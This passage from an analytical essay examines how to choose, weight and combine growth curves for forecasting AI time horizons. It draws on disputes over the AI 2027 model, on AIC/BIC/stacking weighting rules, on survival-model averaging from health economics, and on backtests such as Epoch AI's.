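The continued exponential growth in METR's November 2026 update also counts against the second model, but less strongly, because only a few months had passed since the two forecasts diverged and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Ge and colleagues could also attribute the growth to another breakthrough, but that explanation doesn't help a forecaster much because it is always available.

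They had described their aim as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although they still disclaim any rigorous forecast in the abstract. The failed plateau is a reason to drop that particular ceiling, but S-curves can stay in the set provided the forecaster chooses a range of ceilings on grounds independent of the fit.

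### Does each doubling get easier?

The best-known dispute about faster-than-exponential growth concerns AI 2027, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Part of its supporting model extrapolated METR's time horizons to predict when AI would outdo the best human programmers. The model gave about 45% of its weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

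In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total never reaches 10*T*, however large *n* is. The authors' central value for *T* was 4.5 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months. That date doesn't depend on the starting level, so AI models that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day.

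titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One was a version of the AI 2027 curve, with doublings shrinking by 8.4%, and the other was a quadratic. The fits were almost equally good, but by 2030 the first curve was infinite and the second had reached a few months. titotal endorsed neither. The complaint was that the AI 2027 authors had given heavy weight to one unusual formula without a good reason for preferring it to the alternatives.

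The authors replied that their original case had been underdeveloped, but that they now thought 45% was too low, for two reasons. First, an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited time horizon, so if developers can build one with a finite amount of computing power, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Second, very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and catching mistakes, which are skills that carry over from one task to another, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less progress than going from one minute to two.

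On the starting level, they replied that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable AI models already are, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which delays the whole curve. This addresses the nanosecond example but doesn't give a reason for choosing 10%. When co-author Eli Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings by intuition, the formula turned out to be too aggressive at short time horizons. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved the model's median date from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings.

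The argument from infinite time horizons depends on how the time horizon is defined. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI model could beat them at every length and still fall below METR's 50% success threshold at some length. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a time horizon measured against human performance is probably hyperbolic, while METR's version, which uses a fixed success rate, is probably exponential. If so, each curve could be right for a different measure. Even on the human-relative measure, the argument shows only that the curve must bend eventually, and it could stay straight for the whole of a two-year forecast.

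Recent data fit the AI 2027 curve and a plain exponential about equally well. If the AI 2027 curve starts in April 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months, it averages one doubling every 3.65 months up to November 2026 (leaving out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research). This average is almost exactly METR's latest estimate, but an exponential with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months matches that estimate just as well. Over the following two years, the exponential doubles fewer than seven times, while the AI 2027 curve doubles about 24 times.

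### Near-duplicate curves

Adding candidate curves can change a forecast a lot without any new evidence. A forecaster who gives equal weight to a straight line, an S-curve and a quadratic puts one third of the weight on acceleration. Adding a hyperbola raises this to a half. Adding the AI 2027 curve as well raises it to three fifths, although that curve is itself a hyperbola (with *m* at about 6.6) described in terms of doubling times.

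The standard medical list of six curves has the same flaw. Latimer notes that log-logistic and log-normal curves usually give similar results, and the generalised gamma includes the exponential, Weibull and log-normal as special cases. Weighting all six equally therefore counts the long tails of the log-logistic and log-normal curves at least twice.

It is better to divide the weight first among mechanisms (steady growth, acceleration, slowdown) and then among the curves within each. Whether two curves count as duplicates depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. In the table above, the quadratic and the hyperbola are 0.7 doublings apart after two years, which hardly matters given the measurement error. After four years they are 3.7 doublings apart and represent quite different futures.

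### Closed and open model sets

A set of candidates is closed if one of them is the process that generates the data, and open if none is. More data will eventually move the weight in a closed set to the true curve, but in an open set the weight will move to whichever curve best fits the data so far, and that curve may forecast badly.

Rutherford and colleagues' simulations used an open set. They generated survival data in 32 ways, and none of the curves they fitted was the true one. No method did well in every case, and some that looked reasonable were badly wrong. Averaging would not have fixed the 40-year forecasts described earlier, because every candidate hazard was falling after the trial. The hazard of any weighted average of those survival curves would also have fallen, while the true hazard began to rise after about 12 years.

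Any realistic set of AI growth curves is open, meaning that progress may follow a curve outside the set. Progress might stall for two years and then resume when someone finds a new method, or it might jump with each new family of AI models. The average of a straight line and an S-curve slows down smoothly, so it can't stop and restart. Whatever the weights, it also stays between the lowest and highest candidates on any given date.

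A forecaster can add some of these paths by hand. For example, a stall followed by recovery is two S-curves in succession, much like the second model of Ge and colleagues but with a longer gap between the inflections. Because nobody can list every possibility, the forecaster should also reserve some probability for outcomes that none of the candidates cover. The forecaster has to set that share by judgement, since it can't be estimated by fitting the candidates to the record.

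## Weighting the curves and combining their forecasts

A forecaster who has chosen the candidate curves, and reserved some probability for outcomes outside them, still has to divide the rest among the curves. If curve *k* has weight *w*ₖ and gives an outcome *y* the probability *p*ₖ(*y*), the combined forecast is

*p*(*y*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*y*) + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(*y*)

Analysts usually compute the combined forecast by simulation. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples took simulated results from each candidate model in proportion to its weight and merged them into one set of 5,000 in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (2009). The merged set reflects uncertainty about which model to use and about each model's parameters. If two equally weighted curves each have a standard deviation of one doubling, and their central forecasts are four doublings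 apart, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 doublings.

### Weights based on fit

A curve's likelihood, *L*, is the probability it gives to the observed data when its parameters take their best-fitting values. An extra parameter can never lower the likelihood, so weights based on likelihood alone would favor the most flexible curve. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) therefore adds a penalty for the number of parameters, *p*:

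AIC = −2 ln *L* + 2*p*

Lower scores are better, and each curve's AIC weight is

*w*ₖ = exp(−AICₖ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−AICⱼ/2)

AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict new data from the same process. For a growth trend, that means new measurements from the same years, so a good score does not guarantee accuracy in later years.

The penalty of two points per parameter is only right for large samples. With *n* data points, the small-sample version is

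AICc = AIC + 2*p*(*p* + 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1)

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty that grows with the sample:

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *p* ln *n*

BIC weights use the same formula as AIC weights, with BIC in place of AIC. They approximate the probability that each curve is the true one, if all the curves were considered equally likely beforehand. Jackson and colleagues preferred AIC because they thought disease was too complex for any of their candidates to be true. The same argument applies to AI progress, because no realistic set of curves contains the true one.

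The choice between AIC and BIC weights can matter a lot. Jackson and colleagues compared two operations for a swollen abdominal aorta, using a trial that followed patients for an average of three years. They were unsure whether to include each of three effects on death rates, which gave eight versions of their model. The newer operation had a 1% chance of being worth its cost at £20,000 per QALY with all three effects included, and a 52% chance with none. Averaging over all eight versions gave 7% with AIC weights and 35% with BIC weights.

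### Fifteen points and two curves

Suppose a forecaster has time horizons for 15 AI models and fits a straight line and a quadratic to them. The line has three parameters (its level, its slope and the variance of the errors) and the quadratic has four. The second column below shows the line's weight when the two fit equally well. In the last two columns, the quadratic fits slightly better, with ln *L* higher by one.

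| Rule | Line's weight, equal fit | Line's weight, quadratic slightly better | Combined forecast after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,600 hours |
| AIC | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1,600 hours |
| BIC | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1,400 hours |
| Small-sample AIC | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1,200 hours |

When the curves fit equally well, their weights depend only on the penalties. The line's AIC is lower by 2, which gives it a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Its BIC is lower by ln 15, or 2.7, and its small-sample AIC by 3.8. With the same 15 points, the weight on acceleration can therefore be anywhere from 50% with no penalty to 13% under small-sample AIC.

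A line is a quadratic with no bend, so the two have the same likelihood only if the fitted bend is zero, in which case their central forecasts are also the same. Because the quadratic can't fit worse than the line, the line's AIC weight against it can never exceed 0.73. A small improvement in fit is enough to separate the forecasts. If the 15 releases are evenly spaced over four years, with errors of about half a doubling, raising ln *L* by one implies enough bend to put the quadratic two doublings above the line two years later. The table assumes that the line forecasts 800 hours at that point and the quadratic 3,200, and averages them on the log scale.

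Jackson and colleagues note that it isn't always obvious what *n* should be. The table counts each AI model once. A forecaster who fits the trend directly to passes and failures might instead count each model once for each of METR's 228 tasks. *n* is then 3,420, and if the curves fit equally well, the line's BIC weight rises from 0.79 to 0.98.

Such a large *n* would overstate the evidence. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI model attempted the same task repeatedly, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if METR's formula were right and the attempts were independent. For a trend across releases, it is safer to use the number of releases as *n*.

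### Full Bayesian averaging

BIC is a shortcut for a longer calculation in which the forecaster states two kinds of prior belief: a probability πₖ for each curve, and a distribution for the curve's parameters, θ. The weight is then

*w*ₖ ∝ πₖ × ∫ *L*ₖ(θ) *f*ₖ(θ) dθ

where *f*ₖ is the prior distribution of the parameters. The integral averages the likelihood over all the parameter values that the forecaster thought possible, instead of taking it at the best fit. It needs no separate penalty, because a flexible curve gives some probability to many different records and so less to the one that occurred.

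This method is optimal if one of the curves is true and the priors are right. But it is very sensitive to the priors on parameters, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) warn in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. Widening a prior from a scale of 10 to 100 can cut a curve's weight by a factor of about ten, even when the fit barely changes.

In the 15-point example with equal fit, suppose the size of the errors is known and the forecaster's prior for the quadratic's bend is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings per year squared. The line then gets a weight of about 0.77, which rises to 0.97 if the standard deviation is 3. A forecaster who chooses a very wide prior to be open-minded about acceleration therefore almost rules out acceleration.

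AIC weights also imply a prior. Jackson and colleagues show that they equal BIC weights combined with a prior that favors curves with more parameters, and favors them more strongly as the sample grows. The implied prior probability of the quadratic is 59% with 15 data points and 92% with 1,000.

### Stacking and resampling

Stacking scores the combination instead of each curve separately. The forecaster leaves out one data point *y*ᵢ at a time, refits every curve to the rest, and records the probability each gives to the missing point. The stacking weights are the ones that maximize

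Σᵢ ln( Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ | all data except *y*ᵢ) )

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference between Bayesian averaging and stacking with data from a bell curve centered on 3.4, when the candidates are bell curves centered on each whole number from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayesian averaging puts all the weight on the nearest candidate, the one at 3. Stacking keeps a mixture, which predicts new data better except when the sample is extremely small. Adding a second copy of the candidate at 4 roughly doubles its combined Bayesian weight but doesn't change the stacked forecast. This insensitivity to duplicates would help with AI growth curves, where a hyperbola can enter the set twice under different names.

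The record may be too short to give reliable weights. Yao and colleagues found leave-one-out scores unreliable with fewer than five data points per parameter. With fifteen AI models, the line has exactly five points per parameter and the quadratic has fewer than four. Leaving out a release from the middle of the record also tests whether a curve can fill a gap, which is easier than forecasting. The forecaster can hold out the latest releases instead, but then only a few points determine the weights.

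Another way to use predictive scores is to ask how easily a different model could have scored best. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, 2010) compared implanted heart defibrillators with drugs, using ten versions of a model. The best-scoring version described the risk of death as a quartic function of age (one with terms up to the fourth power). Weights computed directly from the scores gave this version more than 99% of the total weight on one measure and 95% on another.

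Jackson and colleagues then reweighted the observations at random 1,000 times and counted how often each version scored best. The quartic's share fell to 66% on the first measure and 47% on the second. They suspected that its lead had depended heavily on a small number of deaths after age 80. On the first measure, averaging the versions gave a 23% probability that defibrillators were cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY, compared with 6% for the quartic alone and 67% for the original version.

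The latest AI models play a similar role in a capability trend. Their time horizons are the least certain, and they largely determine whether the fitted curve bends. Resampling the set of models would show how much a curve's weight depends on the latest ones.

### Equal weights and expert judgement

Equal weights prevent one curve from dominating because of a small difference in fit, though they don't optimize anything. In *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment Using Model Averaging*, Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2021) point out that with two curves, a BIC gap of five points gives the curve with the lower BIC 92.4% of the weight. If that curve extrapolates badly, the average does too, and in some trials implausible curves get high AIC weights.

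Gallacher and colleagues instead kept every curve that scored within a set distance of the best and weighted them equally. They tried cut-offs of 2, 7 and 10 points for AIC, and 2, 6 and 10 for BIC. The drawback is that a curve's weight changes abruptly at the cut-off. In the equal-fit example, the quadratic's AIC is exactly two points worse than the line's. The quadratic gets no weight if the rule keeps only curves less than two points behind the best, but half the weight if the cut-off is seven points.

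Averaging by any of these rules can still be better than taking the top-scoring curve. Le and Ozer-Stillman (2014), in *Use of Model Averaging Techniques in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in Oncology*, fitted six survival curves to data on a cancer drug. The log-normal curve ranked first by BIC and gave the lowest cost per QALY. When they also considered plausibility and plots of the hazard, they chose the Weibull curve, which raised the cost per QALY by 29%. A BIC-weighted average of all six curves raised it by a similar amount. This single example doesn't establish whether weighting improves accuracy in general.

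Experts can supply the weights when the important evidence is not in the record, such as a coming shortage of chips. The AI 2027 authors did this when they gave 45% of the weight to a curve with shrinking doubling times. It is better to ask experts for prior probabilities before they see how the curves fit, and then update them with the data:

*w*ₖ ∝ πₖ × exp(−BICₖ/2)

If the curves fit equally well in the 15-point example, an expert who starts with a 70% probability of acceleration ends up at 38%, and one who starts at 30% ends up at 10%. If the experts have already studied METR's chart, their starting probabilities reflect its data, and this formula would count that data twice.

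### Four curves fitted to METR's results

Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how little the real record does to settle the weights. Moss used item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. The chance *p* that AI model *j* succeeds at task *i* is given by

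log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*ᵢ(θⱼ − *b*ᵢ)

where θⱼ is the AI model's ability, *b*ᵢ is the task's difficulty, and *a*ᵢ measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, plus a random deviation for each task. These deviations are large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

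Ability follows a trend in release date, again with a random deviation for each AI model. Moss estimated the abilities and the trend together, rather than in two stages as METR did, so the forecasts reflect uncertainty in both. Moss tried four shapes for the trend, using results up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The table gives the mean date, with a 95% interval, at which each trend reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years. Moss links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will automate coding.

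| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating (S-curve) | Almost never | Almost never |

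The linear trend doubles every 4.3 months, so it takes nearly four years to complete the 10.6 doublings from one month to 125 years. The quadratic takes about two years. The gap between the curves therefore grows from ten months at the one-month threshold to 31 months at the 125-year threshold.

All four shapes fit about equally well. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) were all about 0.067, and their leave-one-out log scores differed by at most about six points. Moss treated this as a tie and concluded that a forecaster's priors matter a lot. But if the weights were proportional to the exponential of the log score, a six-point lead would give the best curve about 400 times the weight of the worst.

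Moss's reading is more sensible. Scores of this kind are usually calculated by leaving out one task result at a time. An AI model's results on other tasks already show how able it is, whatever the shape of the trend, so such a score hardly tests the trend. Leaving out whole AI models would test it better, though there are far fewer models than task results.

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

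METR staff replied that results going back to GPT-2 would be harder for the curved shapes to fit. Moss added the older data, and the largest gap in scores shrank to about three points, but no single smooth curve fit the bend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet well. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, then fitted a line with a trend break, and the break fell in early 2024. Stacking gave the broken line 64% of the weight against a straight line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

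METR staff objected more strongly to Moss's 80% time horizons. Moss argued that METR's figures apply to a task of average difficulty for its length, and that the horizon for a randomly chosen task is roughly ten times shorter. METR staff answered that their curve already includes both hard and easy tasks, and Moss accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong. Barry, who had built a similar model, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's were low because they included the noise in estimated task lengths. The stricter definition delays the 125-year date by about 10 months on the quadratic trend and 20 months on the linear one, so the choice of curve still matters more than the choice of definition.

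The intervals in the table are too narrow, as Moss says, because the analysis treats human times as exact. Barry recalled that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had been timed. The priors came from AI coding tools, and Moss didn't test others. The dates are more useful as a measure of how far the curves diverge than as forecasts.

### Averaging probabilities instead of dates

Moss also describes a forecaster who believes in acceleration and gives the quadratic and the power law half the weight each. This forecaster can average the two curves' mean crossing dates because both curves always reach the threshold. Averaging fails if the saturating curve gets any weight, because that curve has no crossing date, and leaving it out of the calculation amounts to giving it no weight.

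Averaging time horizons in hours is no better. The first section's three forecasts for four years ahead (30, 116 and about 2,000 hours) have a mean of about 715 hours, and nearly all of that comes from the highest curve. Giving a hyperbola any weight makes the mean infinite after the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity.

Probabilities avoid both problems. For each date *t*, the forecaster takes the probability *F*ₖ(*t*) that curve *k* has crossed the threshold by then, and averages:

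*P*(crossed by *t*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *F*ₖ(*t*)

The table below combines the curves' forecasts for the 125-year threshold, giving steady growth, acceleration and slowdown a third of the weight each. It leaves out the power law, whose dates are close to the quadratic's. The probabilities come from smooth distributions chosen to match Moss's means and intervals, except the saturating curve's, which is set to zero.

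| By the end of | Linear | Quadratic | Saturating | Average | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 4% | 4 points |
| 2029 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 19% | 15 points |
| 2030 | 1% | 87% | 0% | 29% | 10 points |
| 2031 | 18% | 97% | 0% | 38% | 9 points |
| 2032 | 77% | 99% | 0% | 59% | 21 points |
| 2033 | 99% | 100% | 0% | 66% | 7 points |

The last column has two humps, one in 2029 from the quadratic and one in 2032 from the linear trend. Averaging those two curves' mean dates gives spring 2031, which falls in the dip between the humps. The average probability eventually levels off at about 67% because the saturating curve never crosses.

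Dropping the saturating curve would move the date by which the probability of crossing reaches 50% from summer 2032 to August 2031. If the curve's weight were above 50%, there would be no such date, and the forecaster should say so.

### When to report the curves separately

An average is enough when every plausible set of weights leads to the same decision. Otherwise, readers need to see the separate forecasts, the weights and the rule used to set the weights. Two people could both report a 29% chance of crossing by the end of 2030, the first because every curve gives about 29%, and the second because a single curve gives 87% and the rest give almost nothing. Evidence of acceleration would barely change the first forecast but could triple the second.

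To check whether the weights matter, the forecaster can calculate the weight at which the decision would change. Suppose a company will start building a safeguard now if the chance of a 125-year time horizon by the end of 2030 is above 25%. The chance is 87% under the quadratic, which accounts for almost all of the averaged chance, so the company should start if the quadratic's weight is above about 29%. In the 15-point example with equal fit, the quadratic's weight is 50% with equal weights, 27% with AIC, 21% with BIC and 13% with small-sample AIC. The company should therefore start now under equal weights but not under the other three rules, and a single averaged figure would not show this difference.

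Separate forecasts are also better when the curves differ because of assumptions that can't be tested against past data. Jackson and colleagues averaged their ten versions in 2010, but warned that assumptions about future changes in disease and treatment are generally untestable, and suggested showing how the result changes under different assumptions. For AI, a forecaster might show one forecast in which investment keeps growing at its recent rate and another in which it stalls in 2028, because fitting curves to past time horizons can't determine how much weight each should get.

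## How averaged and single-curve forecasts have done against later data

Fit to past data can't settle which weighting rule to use, and the choice can reverse a decision. A forecaster can learn more by checking forecasts against later data, including forecasts made retrospectively from earlier data. Health economists have tested both averages and single curves this way, while the main AI tests have covered only single curves.

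### How to test a forecast on later data

To test a growth curve, a researcher picks a past date and fits the curve only to data up to that date, which is all a forecaster would have had at the time. They then forecast the later data and record the error. They move the date forward by one observation and repeat until the data run out. Statisticians call this expanding-window testing because the window of data used for fitting grows at each step.

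The researcher should score the error of the central forecast and also the honesty of the interval around it. For time horizons, doublings are the natural unit of error. The errors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ from *n* forecasts combine into a root mean square error:

RMSE = √((*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²) / *n*)

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contained the actual outcome. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time, they are too narrow, even if the central forecasts look good.

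Forecasters can get perfect coverage just by making their intervals very wide, such as from one minute to a thousand years. A better score also penalizes width. For an 80% interval, the standard version adds the width to ten times the distance by which the true value fell outside the interval, so lower scores are better. An interval of 3 to 5 doublings scores 2 if growth is 4.5 doublings and 7 if it is 5.5. An interval of 1 to 7 scores 6 in both cases.

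Part of the case for averaging is algebra and needs no test. If the curves' central forecasts are *f*ₖ, their weighted mean is *f̄* and the outcome is *y*, then

(*f̄* − *y*)² = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *y*)² − Σₖ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f̄*)²

The first sum is the weighted average of the curves' squared errors. The second measures how far apart the curves are and can't be negative, so the averaged forecast's squared error is never larger than the first sum.

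An average of growth curves doesn't always beat the best curve in it. Suppose two equally weighted curves forecast 2 and 6 doublings of growth, so their average is 4. If the actual figure is 4.5, the curves miss by 2.5 and 1.5, and the average misses by only 0.5. If it is 7, they miss by 5 and 1, and the average misses by 3. The average beats both curves only when the actual figure is between 3 and 5. Testing forecasts against later data can show whether outcomes tend to fall between the curves' forecasts or outside them.

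Hindsight can spoil such a test, which should use only the figures that existed at the time of the forecast. Researchers usually fit the latest revised series instead. METR (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, so a test on the corrected values gives a forecaster in January 2026 cleaner data than anyone had then. Hindsight can also affect the list of candidate curves, because researchers may include a curve that nobody would have considered before the change it describes.

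### Twelve kinds of simulated trial

Gallacher and colleagues tested several of the weighting rules on simulated patients, so they knew the true mean survival. They fitted an exponential, a Weibull and a generalised gamma curve to real trials of each of four cancer drugs (dacomitinib, pembrolizumab, pertuzumab and venetoclax), which gave 12 scenarios. For each scenario they simulated 10,000 trials, with follow-up as short as the real trial had when NICE first appraised the drug, and fitted eight curves to each trial's data.

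They then estimated restricted mean survival by different rules. Some used the single curve with the best AIC or BIC. Others used a BIC-weighted average, an equal average of all the curves, or an equal average of only the curves within a set distance of the best score. They also applied the rules after a plausibility screen, which in its main version excluded any curve whose estimate was more than 25% from the truth.

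Without the screen, averaging reduced the scatter of the estimates but not their bias (the average error over all 10,000 runs). Gallacher and colleagues compared the best averaging rule in each scenario with the best rule for picking one curve. Averaging had a lower mean squared error in almost every scenario and never a higher one. It did not reduce bias in any scenario and noticeably increased it in two. It put more estimates within 10% of the truth in four scenarios, put fewer there in another four, and made no real difference in the rest. All four improvements came from the pertuzumab and venetoclax trials, which had the least mature data.

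Averaging did better with the screen. It still left bias unchanged, but it usually put more estimates within 10% of the truth. In the pertuzumab scenario based on a generalised gamma curve, the best single-curve rule came that close in 34% of runs and the best average in 69%. (The paper is inconsistent about its hardest case, and another passage gives a rise from 15% to 58% for a pembrolizumab scenario.) Averaging did little harm where a single curve already worked well. In the exponential pertuzumab scenario, the single curve came within 10% of the truth in 93% of runs and the average in 91%.

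Weighting all the surviving curves equally gave the lowest mean squared error in 9 of the 12 scenarios. Equal weighting with the wider cut-offs also beat BIC weights in 8 or 9 of the 12, depending on the cut-off. The exceptions were mostly exponential scenarios, where BIC already tended to pick the true curve and averaging could only shift weight to wrong ones.

Much of this success depends on the screen, which used the true answer. A real analyst has only expert opinion or a registry of similar patients. When Gallacher and colleagues centred the screen on a figure 10% too high or too low, averaging still matched or beat the best single-curve rule in the Weibull and generalised gamma scenarios, but did worse in the exponential ones. An AI forecaster would rarely know enough to use even the widest version of the screen (50%), which would require knowing a future time horizon to within one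 doubling, when plausible curves can be five doublings apart after two years.

The simulations also made forecasting easier by always including the true curve among the eight candidates. Even the right formula could give a poor forecast, though, because so little follow-up left its parameters uncertain. In the scenarios where a generalised gamma curve had produced the data, fitting that same kind of curve gave an estimate within 15% of the truth in 73% of runs for dacomitinib but only 30% for pertuzumab.

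Gallacher and colleagues did not report how often a stated interval contained the true value. Their 10% figure measures the accuracy of the central estimate, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether averaging gives well-calibrated intervals, which is much of the reason to average.

### Early forecasts of a real trial

Real trials add the problem that none of the candidate curves is the true one. *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts* (Bullement, Willis and colleagues, 2020) used a trial of avelumab, an immunotherapy, in patients with an advanced form of a rare skin cancer. The trial had four planned analyses, each with longer follow-up. Bullement and colleagues fitted standard curves and splines to the data from each analysis, then compared the early forecasts with the survival observed in the last.

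Every curve fitted to the earliest data underestimated mean survival over the first three years, by 0.5 to 1.1 months. Immunotherapy can keep a minority of patients alive for a long time, and that data contained little sign of these long-term survivors.

Splines came closest to the final data, but an analyst would have had no strong reason to choose one from early fit scores, because the more flexible curves typically scored within about two points of the best-fitting curve. On the AIC scale, a curve two points behind the best gets 37% as much weight, so an AIC-weighted average would have given weight to the better forecasts. The average would still have been too low, because every forecast in it was too low.

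The trial therefore supports using averaging to avoid discarding a good curve too early, but not to correct an error that the curves share. In the simulations too, averaging reduced scatter but did not change bias.

### Averaging growth curves for technologies

Technology forecasters had tried averaging long before anyone measured a time horizon. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 curves that other researchers had proposed for the spread of new technologies. Most such curves are S-shaped, but they differ in where growth is fastest, which is called the inflection point. A logistic curve reaches this point at half its ceiling, and a Gompertz growth curve at about 37%. Meade and Islam sorted the 29 curves into three classes by when they reach it.

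Meade and Islam then generated artificial data to test how well measures of fit and stability could identify a good forecasting curve. With these measures, they could identify the right class of curves more easily than the best curve within it. They therefore combined the forecasts of several curves, and the combined forecasts tended to beat the individual ones.

Meade and Islam's result fits the advice to divide weight among mechanisms before dividing it among curves. It is weaker evidence for AI forecasts, because a forecaster of telephone or television ownership knows that households are finite and that growth must level off. Meade and Islam found identifying the class of curve the easier part of the problem, but an AI forecaster doesn't know which class applies over the next few years.

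Much of the general research on combining forecasts is about economic and business series. Clemen (1989) concluded in *Combining forecasts* that simple averages often do as well as complicated weighting schemes. This is puzzling because equal weights are hardly ever the ideal weights, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) were still discussing it in *Forecast combinations* more than thirty years later.

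The usual explanation is that the ideal weights have to be estimated, and the errors in estimating them cost more than the weights gain. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, with a correlation of ρ. The ideal weight on the first is

*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the two forecasts have typical errors of 1 and 1.2 doublings and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, the ideal weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.68. The combined forecast then has a typical error of 0.93 doublings, about 2% lower than the 0.95 from equal weights. A forecaster who estimates the weight from data will do worse than with equal weights if the estimate is typically off by more than 0.18. In the previous section's example, where the curves fit the data from 15 AI models equally well, switching between defensible weighting rules changed the straight line's weight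 by as much as 0.37.

This argument for equal weights depends on both forecasts being unbiased and similarly accurate, in which case the choice of weights matters little. If the list is badly chosen, so that one candidate is much worse than the rest or appears twice under different names, equal weighting can make the combined forecast much less accurate.

### Eight curves on four AI measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is an expanding-window test of AI growth curves, published in April. It covers four measures of capability:

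- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a result for GPT-3.5 added to take the series back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which an AI model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

Epoch fitted eight curves to each series. The slowest was a single straight line. Another used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem step by step) and one for all others. A third was a line allowed one break if BIC favored it. The other five accelerated: a line with a slowly rising slope, a quadratic, a steepening power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Since the time horizon was on a log scale, the exponential curve means the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

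The first fitting windows ended between January 2024 (for the time horizon) and January 2025 (for WeirdML). At each step, Epoch calculated the forecast error for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Before running the test, it chose six months as the main forecast distance, as a compromise between making the forecast realistic and working with a short record.

Epoch also repeated the analysis with four versions of each series. One kept only AI models that set a record, and one kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between them. The main conclusions held in all four.

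On three of the measures, the two separate lines forecast best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the single straight line forecast best. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not trained AI models for such a restricted setting, but also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

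Epoch then checked how secure each win was by removing one release at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time for the daily series, and counting how often another curve overtook the winner. Epoch included any curve that did so in at least 5% of the trials in a set of best performers. On the three accelerating measures, the evidence for some acceleration was strong, but several faster-than-linear curves did well enough that Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

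A forecaster should be careful about treating the two separate lines as proven. The first test windows for the time horizon and the Epoch index ended before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to. A forecaster at that time could have allowed for a trend break of unknown size, but could not have known that it would separate reasoning models from the rest, and the next break may divide models differently.

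The list of curves is also skewed towards acceleration. None of the eight levels off, and five can only bend upwards. This suits a study of whether progress had sped up, but the study can't show how an S-curve would have done. An equal average of the eight would have put five eighths of its weight on acceleration, so if it had beaten the straight line, the choice of curves would have contributed as much as the averaging.

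Consecutive six-month forecasts overlap, so there are fewer independent tests than test windows. At most four separate six-month periods fit between January 2024 and the study's publication in April 2026. The Epoch index and the mathematics index have at most three each, and WeirdML has at most two. With four independent tests, well-calibrated 80% intervals would all contain the actual results 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Intervals so narrow that each has only a 50% chance of containing the result would still all succeed 6% of the time. Even a perfect record would therefore be weak evidence of good coverage, and Epoch did not report coverage.

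### AI forecasts that have met their outcomes

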